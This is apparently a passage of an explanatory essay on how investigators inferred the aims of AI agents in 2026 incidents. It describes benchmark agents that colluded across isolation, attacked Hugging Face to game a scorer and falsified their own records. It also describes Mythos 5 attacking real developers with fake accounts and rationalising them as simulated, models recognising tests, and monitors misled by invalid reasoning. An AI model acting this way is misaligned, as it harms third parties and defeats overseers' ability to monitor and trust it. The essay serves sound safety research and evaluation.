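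Access to training data is the closest equivalent to access to an insurer's working papers. Both can expose an aim that is hard to infer from behavior, and both may be too large to read in full. The training data in the first exercise included documents that described the biases outright, as the Farmers memo described a "desired subsidy". Less explicit data can also help. Lamerton and Roger had an AI monitor rate random samples of 100 training conversations for signs of concern. When one conversation in eight was planted, five of the seven that received the highest rating were planted. When one in 32 was planted, one of the three with the highest rating was, which would still give an auditor a conversation to start from. But working papers can contain people's reasons for a decision, as in Maydak's email about customers who "tend to renew anyway". Training data contain only the examples a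 model learned from, and a model could develop an objective from many examples that each look harmless. So an auditor who finds nothing suspicious in the training data still has to test the model, just as an investigator who finds no revealing emails still has to compare prices with costs.

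## Investigations of what deployed AI agents were trying to do

In July 2026, AI agents attacked real organizations while developers and a government institute were testing the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had planted an aim in these agents, so investigators had no known answer to check their conclusions against. They had to infer the aim from what the agents did and wrote, as California's investigators inferred Farmers' aim from its emails. The investigators of the AI agents also had chains of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts or answers. In one case they could put the model back in the same situation with different information and see whether its behavior changed.

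### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, was running a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a test program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

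OpenAI's first account, on July 21, described agents that were set on finding solutions and took them from Hugging Face's database, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. A month later, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were instead mainly trying to understand the scorer, the automated program that decides whether an agent has passed.

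Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They had more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

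The best reason to doubt the July account is that the agents already had the answers. The first message appeared on the main board on July 8, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. The attack did not take off until July 11. In between, they put most of their joint effort into making a flag look honestly earned. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail anyone who had not earned the flag honestly. OpenAI was not running this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. The real scoring rules alone therefore do not explain the attack.

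METR also had an AI model label the reasoning given by the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could receive more than one label.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring opportunistically | 44 |
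| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The average agent had nearly four reasons, so these counts barely separate interest in the scorer from interest in solutions. When the model had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 percent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 percent. Reclassifying 15 of the 100 agents would make the two groups equal. METR had no time to check the labels in detail and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of another agent's attempt might also show how the scorer worked. The agents that first looked for a way into Hugging Face had started earlier, so their motives may have differed.

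Stealing solutions and studying the scorer were both ways to pass the test, so the two accounts disagree less than they seem to. However, some agents did things that would not help them pass. Several ended their own runs early so that others could learn something about the scorer. One of them believed it had disqualified itself by seeing the flag. It reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero", so it thought it was giving up very little. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which might explain why they helped each other. METR could not investigate this because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

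The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. Its analysis often took the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change under a harmless description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no lies but doubted that it would have caught them. Agents had also falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts, although METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique.

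Almost all the other agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated and locked away after the incident, so METR could not question it or run it again. The most useful experiment would have been to rerun the same agents, changing only one thing by telling them that nobody would check their transcripts. If they had then submitted their flags and left Hugging Face alone, the scorer explanation would be close to certain.

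### Replaying an incident with different facts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to run this kind of experiment on an incident of its own. It had been giving models hacking challenges with open internet access and some safety filters off. On July 28, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which code the project accepts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code and that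 AISI found no resulting harm.

Mythos 5 may not have realized that the people it was attacking were real. It called them "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, AISI did not yet know "to what extent [Mythos 5] believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

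*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI researchers tested that explanation directly. A model on a long task periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers had Mythos 5 write such a summary when it was about to submit the malicious code. They then added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a simulator generated the responses so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, starting from the same summaries, they asked the model whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

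With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it went on to attack in every sample. If the attacks had depended on a mistaken belief, correcting it should have stopped at least some of them. The result resembles rerunning a pricing optimizer without a suspect input and getting the same prices.

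Mythos 5 did not stop when the summary only contained the information that made the attack wrong, but it usually stopped when the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack. With that section, it continued in only three of 25 samples, though with so few samples the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

The replays are weaker evidence of how the attack began, because they start when the model is about to act and its notes presumably already contain the plan. The model might never have made that plan if it had known from the start that the maintainer was real. To find out, the researchers would have to change the facts much earlier in the run.

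Other models behaved similarly. Of the seven that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, six frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between answers and behavior in just three models, all from Anthropic.

Anthropic studied the same transcripts separately. It judged the conduct to be severe overreach and dishonesty, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). That judgment mainly concerns what the model did, while AISI's replays concern why. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning it reached the conclusion that let it continue instead of weighing the evidence. They also offer a less psychological explanation, that its safety training may have carried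 over well to answering direct questions but poorly to long, difficult tasks. Testing this second explanation would require detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

### A model's written reasoning as evidence

The case that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning rests partly on how poor its arguments were. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the project's maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file doesn't show whether the maintainer is an AI. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications more often than any other model in the study.

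All the invalid arguments the researchers saw led to the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Careless reasoning should produce errors in both directions, so this pattern suggests a bias. The bias could arise without any motive to attack, because a model trained largely in artificial environments might treat whatever it encounters as artificial. But this is probably not the complete explanation, since in the replays the attacks continued after the model's answers had changed.

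An honest mistake is a more plausible explanation for four earlier incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

Written reasoning is stronger evidence when it counts against the writer. One of the agents in the Hugging Face attack noted that the attack was outside its task and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Nothing in that passage would help excuse the agent, so it is hard to read as an argument prepared for a reviewer. A claim that the targets are simulated is weaker evidence because it would make the attack acceptable. For the same reason, Maydak's email is stronger evidence about Farmers than a memo written to record legitimate purposes would be.

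How far an agent's reasoning can be trusted also depends on whether the agent expected anyone to read it. METR found that at least a fifth of the agents wanted to alter the record of their actions, but they showed no interest in altering their chains of thought. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that text. That makes the Hugging Face reasoning more credible than most. Developers may have good reasons to train on the reasoning anyway, though this could make it a worse guide to what a model is doing, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges.

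An investigator can conclude little from the fact that a model's chain of thought doesn't mention harm. In the AISI replays, models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In the other attacks, someone who searched the chain of thought for signs of bad intent would find neither an admission nor an excuse.

Bad arguments can also mislead automated monitors. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the conduct in Anthropic's earlier incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning would have made its actions look justified. AISI noticed its incident because data was leaving the network, which was suspicious regardless of what the model had written.

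Reading an AI system's reasoning still works fairly well for detecting deliberate bad behavior. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI oversight is likely to change. In an informal post about the report, Taylor wrote that people can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, either from the chain of thought or because the model admits it. But he expects this to become harder as models get better at subverting oversight and recognizing what situation they are in. One sign of this is that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

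### Models that suspect a test

A model may recognize that a replay is a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Such suspicions can distort the results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack because it believes nobody can be hurt, while one that thinks someone is checking its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) generally doesn't attack.

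The second suspicion makes improvement hard to interpret. Anthropic's newer model Opus 5.5 did not attack in any of the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because the model more often reasoned that it might be in an alignment test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

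By December 2026 the problem had become severe. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, AISI reported that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 tests on such a model and sees no misconduct. If all the tests were informative, the evaluator could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of misconduct is below about 0.3 percent. If only the 40 tests in which the model stated no suspicion are informative, that limit rises to about 7 percent. Even those 40 may not be reliable, because a model can suspect it is being tested without writing that down.

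A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence of good behavior more than evidence of bad behavior. In July, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, so although an attack on simulated people harms nobody, it may show that the model would attack real ones. AISI therefore recommends that evaluators treat misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model has said that the setting is artificial. Insurance regulators have an easier time, at least where insurers must charge the rates they have filed, because an insurer there can't change its price when it suspects that a regulator is looking.

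### Access and control over findings

METR was able to learn as much as it did because OpenAI gave it access. The two agreed on seven questions, and OpenAI set the dates that the investigation would cover. METR could request more data, and OpenAI twice invited the investigators back to fill gaps they had found. METR accepted no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR paraphrased the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. METR stated that the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

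An outside investigator who wants to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from calling in outsiders had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its substantive conclusions.

Anthropic's agreement with METR on its four earlier incidents was broader. For an initial eight weeks, it covered transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allowed employees to share confidential information. Before METR had published anything, Anthropic found a set of transcripts, while collecting them for METR, that its own search had missed and that contained the fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

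In the autumn, both companies gave outsiders more lasting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organizations that would work inside the company. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. If a finding about motive depends on how a company trained its model, the company could treat the key evidence as confidential even though it can't control the conclusion.

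State insurance regulators can investigate a company without being invited. California's regulator could demand Farmers' records and question its employees under oath, and a regulator in a prior-approval state can delay new prices until it gets answers. METR could only request records from OpenAI, and had to accept that the most important model was unavailable. But METR published its findings, including quotations from the agents' reasoning, within seven weeks of the attack, while much of the evidence against Allstate in California is still secret.
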